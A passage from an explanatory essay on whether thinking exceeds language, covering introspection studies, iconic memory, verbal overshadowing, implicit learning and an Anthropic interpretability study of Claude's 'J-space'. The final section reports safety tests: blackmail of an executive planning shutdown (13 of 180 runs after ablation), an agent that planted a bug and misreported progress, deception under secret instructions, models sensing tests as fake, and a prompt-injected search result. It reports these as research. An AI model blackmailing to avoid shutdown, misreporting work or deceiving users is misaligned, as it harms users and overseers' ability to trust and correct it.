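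The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel objects more broadly that people are often wrong even about their own current experience. One of his examples is the colours of dreams. In a survey of American students published in 1942, about 70% said that they rarely or never saw colours in their dreams. When Schwitzgebel asked students the same question about sixty years later, fewer than 20% said so. Dreams may have changed, but he thinks it more likely that people in the age of black-and-white films and photographs came to think of their dreams as black and white.

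Hurlburt can accept this example, since he also distrusts people's general statements about their own minds. Evelyn, for example, was holding a crystal mug when the beeper sounded, and said that she always paid attention to it because she liked its weight. But when the interviewer asked about that exact moment, she said she had been aware only of the two internet companies.

Another of Schwitzgebel's examples is harder to dismiss. A person stares straight ahead while someone slowly moves a playing card in from the edge of their vision. Most people expect to recognise the card while it is still well off to the side, but find that they can't until it is nearly in front of them. They have used their peripheral vision all their lives without realising how little detail it gives them. They are wrong about something that is always present, so the mistake is not simply a failure to remember.

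In their 2007 book *Describing Inner Experience?*, Hurlburt and Schwitzgebel interviewed a young woman they call Melanie about what she was experiencing when the beeper sounded, and argued about how far to believe her. Schwitzgebel worried that a participant may forget most of an experience within moments, then reconstruct it from her general ideas about the mind, guided by the interviewer's questions. Repeated interviews might make her descriptions more consistent without making them more accurate.

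Hurlburt replies that the method aims only at obvious features of experience. One woman, for example, was watching a police programme and yelling in her head at the television to turn the sirens off, which would be hard to miss. The restriction is sensible, but it makes the method better at showing that words were present than that they were absent, because faint or fragmentary inner speech is not obvious.

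Psychologists had a similar argument a century ago. Researchers in Würzburg, Germany, reported thoughts without images. Edward Titchener, at Cornell University, insisted that well-trained observers could always find at least a faint image if they looked hard enough. Neither side could convince the other, and the dispute helped to discredit introspection as a method. Hurlburt and a colleague later reread the original reports and concluded that observers at both places had described much the same experience, and that the researchers had differed only in how they interpreted it.

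That is reassuring about the experience, though it comes from someone with a stake in the question. It does not help with the faint images. Hurlburt and Akhter accept that it may be impossible to tell an extremely faint image from no image, and they do not try. Reports of "no words" should therefore be taken to mean that the participants could find none.

Brain scans can partly check these reports. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique mention a study in which areas for producing speech were active when a participant reported speaking to herself, and areas for understanding speech were active when she reported hearing an inner voice. Results like this suggest that people's descriptions are related to their brain activity, but they do not yet show that the language network is inactive during unsymbolized thinking.

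### Sentences that stop early

Even if Abigail was right that she experienced no words, her brain might have been preparing a sentence. Vicente and Martínez-Manrique propose that unsymbolized thinking is inner speech that stops before it acquires any sound. Their account has these steps:

1. A person forms an unconscious intention to express a thought.
2. Her brain selects meanings and arranges them according to the grammar of her language.
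3. It works out how the words will sound.
4. It prepares commands for the muscles that produce speech.
5. At each stage, the brain also predicts the result, so that it can check that the speech is going to plan.

If the process stops after the fourth step, the person experiences the predicted sound and meaning, as in ordinary inner speech. If it stops after the second, only the predicted meaning becomes conscious, and she has a thought without words. On this account, a thought like Abigail's would seem wordless but still have the structure of a sentence in her language.

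Vicente and Martínez-Manrique's main evidence is how easily participants can put such thoughts into words. Dorothy said that "it sounds like an old lady" described her thought better than "I sound like an old lady". They argue that such a fine difference is easiest to explain if English grammar had already shaped the thought.

But Dorothy may have formed the preference only when she tried to describe the thought afterwards. The two versions also differ in meaning, since one is about a noise and the other about Dorothy, and she could have noticed that difference without grammar. Evelyn's shifting versions fit the proposal less well. If her brain had already arranged a sentence, one might expect her to repeat it, though Vicente and Martínez-Manrique think small variations are compatible with their view. They also concede that Fodor's language of thought remains a possible explanation.

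The reading study gives a simpler reason not to draw conclusions about brain processes from such reports. Students following a Hemingway story must be processing language, yet in most of the sampled moments they reported no words, either from the story or of their own. So people can process language without experiencing words, and the same could be true when they wonder about a friend's truck.

Descriptive Experience Sampling can therefore establish that many people, after careful questioning, sincerely report definite thoughts in which they can find no words. These reports make it hard to maintain that everyone experiences all their thinking as inner speech. The method cannot rule out language processing, however, and Hurlburt and Akhter accept that all thinking might turn out to be in words at some deeper level.

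Hearing an inner voice also doesn't prove that someone thinks in words, as Fedorenko has pointed out. S.A. and G.S., who reasoned well despite severe aphasia, provide better evidence about the format of thinking than Abigail does, because they had lost most of the language needed to form inner sentences, even unnoticed ones.

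## Perception, memory and skill that exceed description

Hurlburt had no independent record of what Abigail was thinking when the beeper sounded. When experimenters control what people see or learn, they can compare what people say with other evidence of what those people know.

People may say less than they know because they lack the words, run out of time, forget details before they can report them, or can't access knowledge that still guides what they do. More words or time would close some of these gaps, so a small vocabulary or a short deadline is poor evidence that thought exceeds language. Knowledge that guides people's choices but that they can't access to put into words is much better evidence.

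### Twelve symbols and a tone

People who glimpse a card full of letters can usually name only about four, but they insist they saw more. To test this, Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, showed cards to five people for a twentieth of a second each. When he asked for a "whole report", in which they wrote down every symbol they could, they got about 4.3 right on average, no matter how many more the card contained or how he arranged them. Leaving the card visible for half a second made no difference.

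For a "partial report", they had to write down only one row. The largest cards had three rows of four letters and digits. As the card disappeared, a high, middle or low tone signalled which row to report. The viewers couldn't know in advance which row it would be, so Sperling treated their answers as a random sample of what they had available, much as an examiner uses a few questions to estimate what a student knows. On average they got just over three of the four symbols right, and they would presumably have done as well on either of the other rows. The calculation is therefore:

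symbols available = average number correct in one row × number of rows = 3.03 × 3 ≈ 9.1

Sperling then changed the timing of the tone.

| When the tone sounded | Share of the row correct | Symbols available, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the card appeared | 82% | 9.8 |
| As the card disappeared | 76% | 9.1 |
| One second later | 38% | 4.6 |

After a second, the partial report was hardly better than the whole report. The extra symbols had been available only briefly, in what psychologists now call iconic memory. The viewers had about 41 bits available when the card disappeared and could report about 19.

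The difference arose because most of the symbols faded before the viewers could store them in a lasting form. Vocabulary can't explain it, because "B" is a complete description of the letter B for this purpose, and the viewers had as long as they liked to write. They could have reported any one of the symbols if the right tone had sounded. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the viewers had more in mind than they could report, at least for a fraction of a second, but it is no evidence that any of it was impossible to put into words.

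### Whether the viewers saw every letter

The philosopher Ned Block thinks Sperling's result reveals something about consciousness. Block (2011), in *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Just before the tone, a viewer's brain contains enough information to identify three or four symbols in any row.
2. Viewers say that they saw all or almost all of the symbols, so this information was probably part of their conscious experience.
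3. They can take only three or four symbols into working memory, where they can think about them and report them.
4. Therefore, people consciously experience more than they can think about or report at that moment.

Block compares the letters to lottery tickets. He thinks a viewer could have reported any one of them, just as any ticket could have won, even though most had to go unreported.

Whether the information was conscious is disputed. Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett hold that the brain stores the letters' identities unconsciously until the tone draws attention to one row. On a common version of this view, the viewer at first sees letter-like shapes without seeing which letters they are. People might think they saw every letter for the same reason that a child might think the refrigerator light is always on: it is on whenever the child looks. Although people have the impression of a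 richly detailed visual world, Dennett, Cohen and Kanwisher propose in *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?* that they see a few things in detail and the rest as summary statistics, such as the average colour of a bed of flowers.

Block replies that nobody has independent evidence of such a detailed unconscious memory, and that it is hard to understand what it would be like to see a letter with no particular shape. *An embarrassment of richnesses* raises a similar problem for averages. If a person sees a group of circles through a representation of their average size, all the circles should look the same size, but people can see that they differ.

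Recent research suggests that the statistics are richer than critics of Block supposed. Hansmann-Roth, Kristjánsson and colleagues (2021), in *Dissociating implicit and explicit ensemble representations reveals the limits of visual perception*, found that people take in more about a set's statistics than they explicitly report. *Explicit access to detailed representations of feature distributions* finds that people can also report more than an average and a spread. After a brief look at a set of coloured items, they could say accurately how common any given colour was. To do this by remembering individual items, they would have needed to hold 20 to 35 of them in working memory, far more than the usual three or four. This weakens the objection about the circles, since a person who represents the whole range of sizes does not have to see all the circles as the same size. But people could know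 that a fifth of the items were green without knowing which ones, so the result doesn't show that they see every item.

The other line of research weakens Block's argument, which works only if the tone merely selects from what the viewer already consciously sees. *Retrospective Attention Gates Discrete Conscious Access to Past Sensory Stimuli* reports that directing people's attention to a stimulus after it had disappeared could make them consciously perceive it. Sperling's tone might have done the same for a row of letters. If so, the viewer could report the row because her brain had stored it, even if she hadn't consciously seen those letters before the tone.

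Neither side can find out what the viewer experienced without asking her, and her answer is what they dispute. For the relation between thought and language, though, it may not matter who is right. If Block is right, the viewer can't think about the extra letters or report them until they enter working memory. If his critics are right, the letters are unconscious sensory information. *A neuronal basis of iconic memory in macaque primary visual cortex* links this kind of memory in monkeys to one of the earliest stages of visual processing, although Block places its higher capacity in later areas. Either way, Sperling showed that perception briefly exceeds report, but not that thought does.

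### Five words for a picture

Sperling told his viewers exactly what to report, but other researchers have tried to measure the richness of experience by letting people choose their own words. In one study, people saw a photograph for about a fifteenth of a second and then wrote five words about it. Their words tended to be specific to that photograph, and the researchers concluded that a glance is enough for a detailed experience.

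Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024), in *More than words*, tested this measure by removing the color from photographs or blurring them. If people's words reflected what they saw, the words should have become less specific. Removing the color did not make them less specific in either of two large studies. Blurring made them slightly less specific in one study but not in the other, although people in a separate test clearly found the blurred photographs less rich.

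Between 24% and 30% of the words did not describe anything in the picture. Many were reactions such as "cute". Another 4% to 7% of all the words named things that would have fitted the scene but weren't there, as if someone had glimpsed a kitchen and written "kettle". Hirschhorn and Mudrik suspect that people grasped the picture's general theme and filled in the rest. They can't rule out that people really seemed to see the missing objects, but people were less confident about these words than about words for things that were there.

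Vocabulary also limits how well word lists measure what a person saw. Hirschhorn and Mudrik imagine photographs of the Eiffel Tower taken from many angles. The views would look quite different, but people would probably write "Paris" and "tower" for most of them. So a list can suggest more detail than the person saw, or leave out detail that she did see.

### Describing the bank robber

Describing something can also interfere with what the speaker knows about it. In 1990 Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others listed American states and their capitals. When they later tried to pick him out of a line-up, the success rate was about 25 percentage points lower among those who had described him. The researchers called this effect verbal overshadowing.

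Later studies mostly found smaller effects, and some found none. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014) therefore organised a much larger test, published as *Registered Replication Report*. Thirty-one laboratories showed people the original 44-second video, had half of them describe the robber for five minutes, and then showed everyone the same line-up of eight faces. The laboratories registered their plans in advance, so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis afterwards.

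The organisers had meant to have people do a crossword before the description, as in the main 1990 experiment, but the instructions mistakenly put it afterwards. When a laboratory noticed, 22 of the teams ran the study again in the intended order, which gave results for both orders.

| Study | What people did between the video and the line-up | Drop in correct identifications after describing |
|---|---|---|
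| 1990 | Another task, then the description | 25 points |
| 2014, 31 laboratories | The description, then a 20-minute crossword | 4 points |
| 2014, 22 laboratories | A 20-minute crossword, then the description | 16 points |

The effect is therefore real but depends heavily on timing. People who did the crossword before describing the face had seen it 20 minutes earlier, and they went straight from the description to the line-up. The larger drop could come from describing a weaker memory, from having no break before the line-up, or from both.

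Some of the drop might also reflect caution. The robber was always in the line-up, so a witness who became more likely to answer "not present" would score worse even if her memory were just as good. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* notes that nearly all earlier studies had this limitation. Using different materials, it found that both young and older witnesses made fewer correct identifications after giving a description.

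*Verbal Overshadowing of Memories for Fencing Movements Is Mediated by Expertise* sets out two explanations that Schooler proposed. One is that describing a face creates a second, inaccurate memory that competes with the visual one. A witness who wrote "thin face, dark hair" may start looking for any man who fits those words. The other is that describing a face makes people attend to separate features, whereas recognising it depends on seeing it as a whole. The second explanation fits Polanyi's account of how people recognise faces.

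The explanations have different implications for what words leave out. If the description competes with the visual memory, it must be a poor copy of that memory. If describing only changes how people look at faces, even a very good description might do harm, and the effect is little evidence of what the words left out. The second explanation would also fit the smaller drop in the first 2014 study, because a habit of attending to features might fade during a crossword.

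On either explanation, the memory of the face can survive being described. Brandimonte, Schooler and Gabbino, in *Attenuating Verbal Overshadowing*, discuss an experiment from the 1990 paper in which people had limited time to choose a face. Describing the face then impaired recognition less, as one would expect if people retrieve an accurate visual memory before the misleading verbal one. *Remembering Social Events* likewise says that, according to most research, the stored memory of the face does not necessarily change.

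According to the fencing paper, overshadowing is most likely when a person can perceive something better than she can describe it, as is usually true of faces. Her words then get in the way of a memory she still has. This is good evidence that the memory is not itself a description, because if it were, writing it down should have helped her remember it.

### The row of checkers

Children sometimes show with their hands an idea that is missing from what they say. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow has studied this with number problems. In one, an experimenter lays out two equal rows of checkers, spreads one row out and asks whether the rows still have the same number of checkers.

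*Gestures can help children learn mathematics* describes a boy who says that the top row has more checkers "because you moved them". As he speaks, he points to the first checker in each row, then the second in each, and so on. His answer is wrong, but he is pairing the checkers one to one with his gestures, which is an important step towards the right answer. Researchers call this a gesture–speech mismatch.

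Children who produce mismatches on a problem are more ready to learn how to solve it when someone teaches them. This is the best evidence that adults aren't reading too much into his pointing, though he might just be following the rows with his finger. *Integrating Embodied Cognition and Information Processing* describes similar findings with 9- to 12-year-olds, who produced more mismatches on harder problems about what an equals sign means, such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5. The number and type of mismatches indicated how ready they were to learn.

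Something similar happens in younger children, but their gestures add to their words instead of contradicting them. A toddler who points at a ball and says "mine" has two ideas to combine but can't yet put both into words. According to *Hand Gestures and How They Help Children Learn*, children who combine words and gestures in this way more often at 18 months produce more complex sentences at three.

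The boy with the checkers has a different problem. He seems to have an idea that guides his hands but that he doesn't use when he answers or explains. He probably knows enough words to say "this one goes with that one", nobody is hurrying him, and he doesn't have to remember the checkers because they are in front of him. This failure of access supports the claim that his thinking contains more than his sentence does. It doesn't show that the idea can't be put into words, since older children state it easily.

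Gesture may also help to form the idea. In *The effects of gesture and action training*, children who learned gestures for equals-sign problems solved significantly more of them four weeks later than children who learned actions on objects. If gesture does help, the boy's hands may be helping him work out the answer as well as showing his teacher how far he has got.

### Strings that look right

Adults have skills they can't explain, and Polanyi took these as evidence that people know more than they can tell. One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A physicist can state a rule for how sharply to steer, given the speed and the angle of lean, but most cyclists don't know it, and learning it wouldn't keep a beginner upright. So someone can describe how a skill works even when the people who have it can't, and the description may not replace practice.

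It is hard to measure exactly what a cyclist knows. In the late 1960s the psychologist Arthur Reber began to study a simpler case, in which the experimenter invents the rules. The rules form an artificial grammar, a diagram of points joined by arrows, each labelled with a letter. Following the arrows from start to finish produces a string such as XMXRTTVTM or VTTVTRM. As *Manipulating attentional load in sequence learning through random number generation* explains, people first memorise some of these strings without knowing that there are rules. The experimenter then tells them that the strings followed rules and asks them to sort new strings by whether they follow the same rules. They typically do better than chance, although they can say almost nothing about the rules.

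*Unconscious knowledge* cites an experiment in which people also rated their confidence. When they said they were literally guessing, they were still right 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This figure comes from only ten people, whose scores varied widely.

Sceptics reply that these people may have learned something simpler that they could have stated. In 1990 Pierre Perruchet and Chantal Pacteau argued that learners mostly remember which pairs of letters occurred together. Someone who remembers often seeing TV and never TX can reject many wrong strings without knowing the grammar. If she is asked for "the rules", she may say she doesn't know any, because a few familiar pairs hardly seem to count. Don Dulany and colleagues had earlier asked people to mark the letters that made each string right or wrong, and found that the marks could account for their accuracy.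 On this view, people report less than they know because they are asked the wrong question. People may also say "I'm guessing" when they have a slight preference they don't trust, so saying it doesn't prove that they are aware of nothing.

Researchers designed later experiments to address these objections. *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars* used sequences in which an early item determines a much later one, as an opening bracket requires a closing one, so remembering neighbouring pairs is not enough to spot a mistake. People still learned to recognise correct sequences, and did so even when they thought they were guessing. When asked to choose the *incorrect* sequence, they were still quite likely to choose the correct one. If they had known consciously which was which, they could have followed the instruction. The researchers also found a little conscious knowledge.

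Awareness seems to go with better performance. In *A Single Paradigm for Implicit and Statistical Learning*, people learned an invented language without being told about its grammatical words. Seven noticed the pattern and could describe it, and they judged 80% of items correctly during training. Another seven could report no pattern but still got 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. The groups are too small to say how much awareness helps, but the unaware learners had clearly learned something.

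People probably do acquire some knowledge of this kind that they can't state, though less than Reber's early results suggested. They can't state it because they lack access to it. They have the vocabulary, since the letters have names, they have time to answer, and the knowledge lasts long enough to guide their choices. Because sorting strings is a form of judgement, this is better evidence than Sperling's letters that thought, and not just perception, exceeds what people can say.

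It may still be possible to put the knowledge into words. The experimenter can write out the whole grammar, but the learner may not have learned that grammar. She may instead have a sense of which strings resemble the ones she studied. Describing that sense fully might take a long list of strings and degrees of similarity, which could be written in principle, though not by her. If pressed for a rule, she may invent one, as the shoppers did when they explained their choice of stockings. Giving her more strings to sort is a better way to find out what she knows.

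## What language models represent without saying it

Arthur Reber could find out what his volunteers had learned about strings of letters only by asking them questions or giving them more strings to sort. Researchers can record every number a language model computes. They can also change some of those numbers, run the model again on the same text and see whether its answer changes. Nobody can do either with a human brain, because scanners miss most of the detail and no instrument can replace one idea with another.

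In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this advantage to look for things that a model represents but does not write. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called the Jacobian lens and what they found with it, mostly in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They compare their findings to the global workspace, a hypothesised limited store in the brain whose contents are available to many processes at once, including speech.

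### From numbers to words

After its last layer, a model uses a fixed table to turn the activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine what it writes next. Activations in the middle layers have no direct link to words like this, because later layers transform them further.

The Jacobian lens estimates this link. If someone makes a tiny change to an activation in a middle layer, the final activations also change, both at that position in the text and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these effects, and the lens uses its average:

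J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and position t, and t′ is the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. To read an activation, they multiply it by this average and then score the result as if it came from the last layer:

scores = W · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ, t))

W is the model's own table for scoring tokens, and "norm" rescales the numbers, as the model does before using that table. The highest-scoring tokens are the readout.

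The average matters because a change can affect the same word differently in different texts. Suppose one change raises the score for "spider" by 4 in a text about webs, by 1 in a recipe and by 1 in a contract. The average is 2, so the change generally makes the model more likely to produce "spider". If another change raises the score by 4 in the text about webs but lowers it by 2 in each of the others, the average is 0 and the lens does not detect it. The lens therefore detects words that the model is generally disposed to produce, now or later, even if it is about to write something else.

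For each token, the lens also gives a direction in the state space of activations. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a mixture of enough word directions could reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few at a time:

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ + remainder

Each v is the direction for one token, each a is zero or more, and k is usually at most 25. J-space is the set of all points that exactly equal such a short sum. An activation's J-space part is the point in J-space nearest to the activation.

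The researchers chose 25 directions because, in the middle layers, that was typically about the point where adding another improved the match less than adding a random direction would. With 25 directions, the J-space part never explained more than 10% of the activations' variance (how widely they spread around their average) beyond what random directions explained.

Several of the 25 directions may represent a single idea. When Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the readout at any moment across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two in any single layer. But when it read a list of 80 related words, such as animals, nearly all 80 were in the readout after it had read only the first few. In that case, the many directions seem to represent one idea, the category.

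### Nine, then seven

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2. It copied the sentence and wrote nothing about the calculation. Partway through the word "crookedly", a readout of its activations showed "arithmetic" and "math" first, then "nine" in later layers and "seven" in still later ones. In the last few layers, the readout switched to "edly", the next piece of text.

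Such targets almost never appeared in J-space when the prompt did not mention them. But merely mentioning a target put it there almost as often as telling the model to concentrate on it, so the example is weaker evidence than it seems that a model can call up content on demand. Better evidence is that targets appeared much less often when the prompt described them as irrelevant to the task than when it merely mentioned them. Telling the model not to think about a target had little effect, much as people who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of one.

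The answer to the sum also reached the top five words of the readout less often when the model had to concentrate on something else at the same time, such as citrus fruits: in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when it only had to do the sum.

### The spider that became an ant

A word in the readout may be a by-product the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues changed the activations. Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The readout included "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers measured how far the activation pointed in the "spider" direction and in the "ant" direction, then swapped the two amounts, changing nothing else. The model then answered "6".

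They repeated this with 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to match the replacement in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and with the larger Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swaps of the unspoken step took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than direct swaps of the answers. This suggests that the model represents the spider before the number of legs, and that the swaps don't work just because the "spider" direction has some "8" mixed into it.

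The same swap can also change the answers to several kinds of question. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answer for the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. In a larger test with countries, months, animals and number words, swaps produced the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps. At normal strength, swaps worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. The model may handle small numbers outside J-space, or represent them in a way that the directions for number words don't match.

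Gurnee and colleagues' next test bears most directly on whether the reasoning needs words. They found a concept's activation pattern without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts about the concept. They then split the pattern into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped one part at a time.

| Task | Share of the pattern's variance in J-space | Success after swapping the J-space part | Success after swapping the remainder |
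|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item the model has picked, such as a sport | 6–7% | 59% | 5% |
| Answer a two-step question | 10–15% | 61% | 28% |

In the first row, success means the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the second, it means the new answer was the most likely one.

The 28% success rate came mostly from the remainder acting through the concept's J-space part. When the researchers held that part at its original values, success fell to 6%. For these questions, a small word-linked part of the pattern had most of the influence on the answer.

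### Spanish that stays Spanish

Other tasks hardly depend on J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that never named the language and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's activations.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |
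| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |

Eight passages gave much the same results. "Spanish" appeared in the readout about equally often whether or not the swap affected the answer, so a word's presence there doesn't show that the model is using it. The model apparently represents the language of the passage in at least two ways and uses only one of them to answer questions about it.

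Sometimes information stays out of J-space until the model is asked about it. When the model continued text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared and the model answered "46". Swapping the forties for the sixties changed this answer to "65" but did not move the line breaks. Unlike Reber's learners, who could hardly state the rules that guided their choices, the model could state the number when asked, so content that is missing from J-space at one moment is not necessarily impossible to put into words.

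Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed J-space more broadly. In some layers, they removed the ten strongest word directions at each position, apart from those for words the model was likely to write next. This removed only part of J-space, though Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes it as deleting J-space entirely.

Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently. Even the heaviest suppression barely affected its scores on multiple-choice questions, judging whether sentences were grammatical, or finding answers in a passage. But its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It also did much worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, translating, answering trivia questions and writing sonnets. Its performance on school maths problems fell much less when it wrote out its working, probably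 because the text then held the intermediate results.

These results only partly fit a division between reasoning and fluent writing. Performance fell on trivia questions, although few of them seem to need several steps, but not on multiple-choice questions from academic subjects. Gurnee and colleagues think the affected tasks require the model to produce something from what it has inferred. They also suggest that one could define automatic processing as whatever doesn't need J-space, but that would make it true by definition that automatic processing bypasses J-space. They concede that they can't predict which tasks will need J-space.

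### Search results that looked fake

Some of the words in J-space amount to assessments that the model never states. In one safety test, a program prompted Opus 4.5 to search for anything it was curious about. The model looked up recent research on how language models work inside, and the program returned fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its team for such research. The model ignored these results and reported made-up progress in the field. But partway through the fabricated results, the readout had included "fake", "false", "fraud" and "injection" ("prompt injection" means planting text to manipulate a model). Someone who read only the reply would not have known that the search had returned anything suspicious.

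Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model left the results out because it had recognised them as an attack. That is plausible, but in this case they only read the activations, so they did not show that this recognition caused the omission.

The researchers did intervene in another test, in which Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Early in the emails, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. When they removed the directions for "fake", "fictional" and similar words, it wrote this in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. So the model's assessment that the situation was fake affected what it did, although it usually also stated that assessment.

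Other assessments went unstated. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 choices with no agreed right answer, such as between improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap. They then wrote the start of its reply, choosing the option it had not preferred. The word "BUT" rose sharply in the readout, yet in 88% of cases the model continued by arguing for that option.

A single word needs interpreting, however. "Fictional" might mean that the model is treating a situation as a test, or merely that someone has mentioned a novel. Gurnee and colleagues also report that they cannot make sense of some readouts.

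### A question that nobody asks

If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then changing what it would say should also change what it does. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5 with a method they call counterfactual reflection training:

1. The model starts a task, and the researchers stop it at a random point.
2. They add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
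3. The model writes a short reflection, with the help of twenty principles from the document in which Anthropic sets out Claude's values.
4. The researchers delete the principles and train the model to write the same reflection when it sees only the unfinished task and the question.

They did this with 10,000 tasks. The model learned only to write the reflections, not to do the tasks differently, and nobody asked it to reflect in the later tests.

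In one test, a software agent that had failed to find a bug and planted one itself had to report on its progress. The reports' average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 before the training to 0.07 after it. In another test, the model played a professional with secret instructions to mislead the user, and its average deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05. Another language model graded both tests.

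After the training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared more often in the readout before the model had written anything. The researchers then removed the directions for such words. In the first test, the trained model's score rose from 0.07 to 0.22, reversing about five sixths of the improvement, while the untrained model's score stayed at 0.25. In the second test, the trained model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.23, reversing a little over half of the improvement. The untrained model also became more deceptive in this test, going from 0.38 to 0.48.

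Reading thousands of reflections about honesty might make a model more honest in some general way unrelated to what it is disposed to say. The first test counts against this, because removing a set of word directions undid most of the change and had no effect on the untrained model. The second test is more compatible with it, and Gurnee and colleagues accept that some of the improvement in that test may come from changes the lens does not detect.

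### What outsiders found

Anyone can try the lens on models whose weights are public. *J-Space* (2026), a Hugging Face article, used Anthropic's code on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The word "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and was the top word in the next three layers. An older method, which scores the activations directly without the averaged Jacobian, did not show "spider" until after layer 26. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring the inside of models, shows the same spider example with a Qwen model. *JLence*, another project, rebuilt the method from its description and ran it on small Qwen and Gemma models.

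These efforts make it unlikely that the readouts are unique to Claude. But the case for J-space depends more on the swaps and suppression than on the readouts, and a list of words from Gemma doesn't test either one. Anthropic says Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently reproduced some of the findings on an open model.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic asked him to write, Nanda says the lens is clearly finding something significant, whether or not it resembles a global workspace. He also warns that it is easy to read too much into explanations that researchers devise after seeing their results. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research.

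When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 not to think about something while it copied a sentence, the word "damn" appeared in the readout in 82% of trials. They tentatively interpret this as the model registering that it had failed, but they point out that they have not shown that the failure caused the word to appear. The instruction alone might have caused it.

### A search that could find only words

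Anthropic concludes that Claude's workspace is "built almost entirely out of words". This conclusion is hard to test with the lens, which compares activations only with directions for tokens. The lens can find only content that matches tokens, even if the workspace also contains other content. Nanda similarly distinguishes J-space from the model's real "cognitive space", which J-space may only approximate.

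The swaps are better evidence than the readouts because they could have shown that the remainder mostly determined the model's answers. But Gurnee and colleagues mainly used questions whose unspoken step has a short name, such as "spider" or "China". If a model judged that two stories have a similar mood by comparing patterns that no word describes, these experiments would not have detected the comparison.

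Long names are a smaller problem. The lens shows "photosynthesis" only as the fragment "phot" because the model's vocabulary splits the word into several tokens. The researchers built a second lens from contexts in which the model was about to write each of some 12,700 common words. This lens showed "photosynthesis" whole, but it still required a list of words to search for.

To look outside J-space, the researchers compared activations for texts with and without some property, such as the past tense, and removed the J-space part of the difference. They used what remained to measure the property. Past-tense sentences raised this measure by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the readout. Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python raised "Python" in the readout but barely moved the measure of the code's programming language. The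 model therefore represents some properties of a text separately from their names. But a researcher has to think of a property before measuring it, so this method also tends to find things that people have words for.

In a forum comment, Pranav Viswanath describes adding one concept to a model's activations inside J-space and another outside it. The model named only the first, but a separate program identified both by translating the activations into descriptions. This evidence is informal and comes from artificially changed activations, but it fits the view that a model can contain information it does not report. Viswanath also found that the model's ability to report a concept rose smoothly as he counted more directions as part of J-space, so the limit of about 25 directions may not mark a real boundary.

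More than nine tenths of the variance lies outside J-space, but this share does not measure how much of a model's thinking is wordless. Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first is +10 or −10, depending on whether the token's position is odd or even. The second is +1 or −1, depending on whether the answer to a question is yes or no. The second number accounts for only about 1% of the variance but contains the whole answer. Much of what Gurnee and colleagues found outside J-space was similar bookkeeping that few people would call thought, such as a pattern for the first digit of a page range in a citation.

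The results are still good evidence for surplus, the claim that an internal state carries more than the sentence does. A model that writes only "8" has also represented a spider, and that representation helped produce the answer. But the results aren't evidence for inexpressibility, the claim that some internal content can't be put into words, because the lens finds only content that the model is disposed to say.

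The results are mixed on the format claim, that thinking does not use the format of a natural language. Some of the model's reasoning passes through directions linked to words, which is evidence against the idea that a model thinks in a wholly wordless medium and translates the result at the end. But these directions seem more like concepts with English labels than English words, because they can guide answers in another language. When the researchers asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the readout alongside the Chinese answer. Replacing the directions for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the model's answer to the Chinese word for "long".

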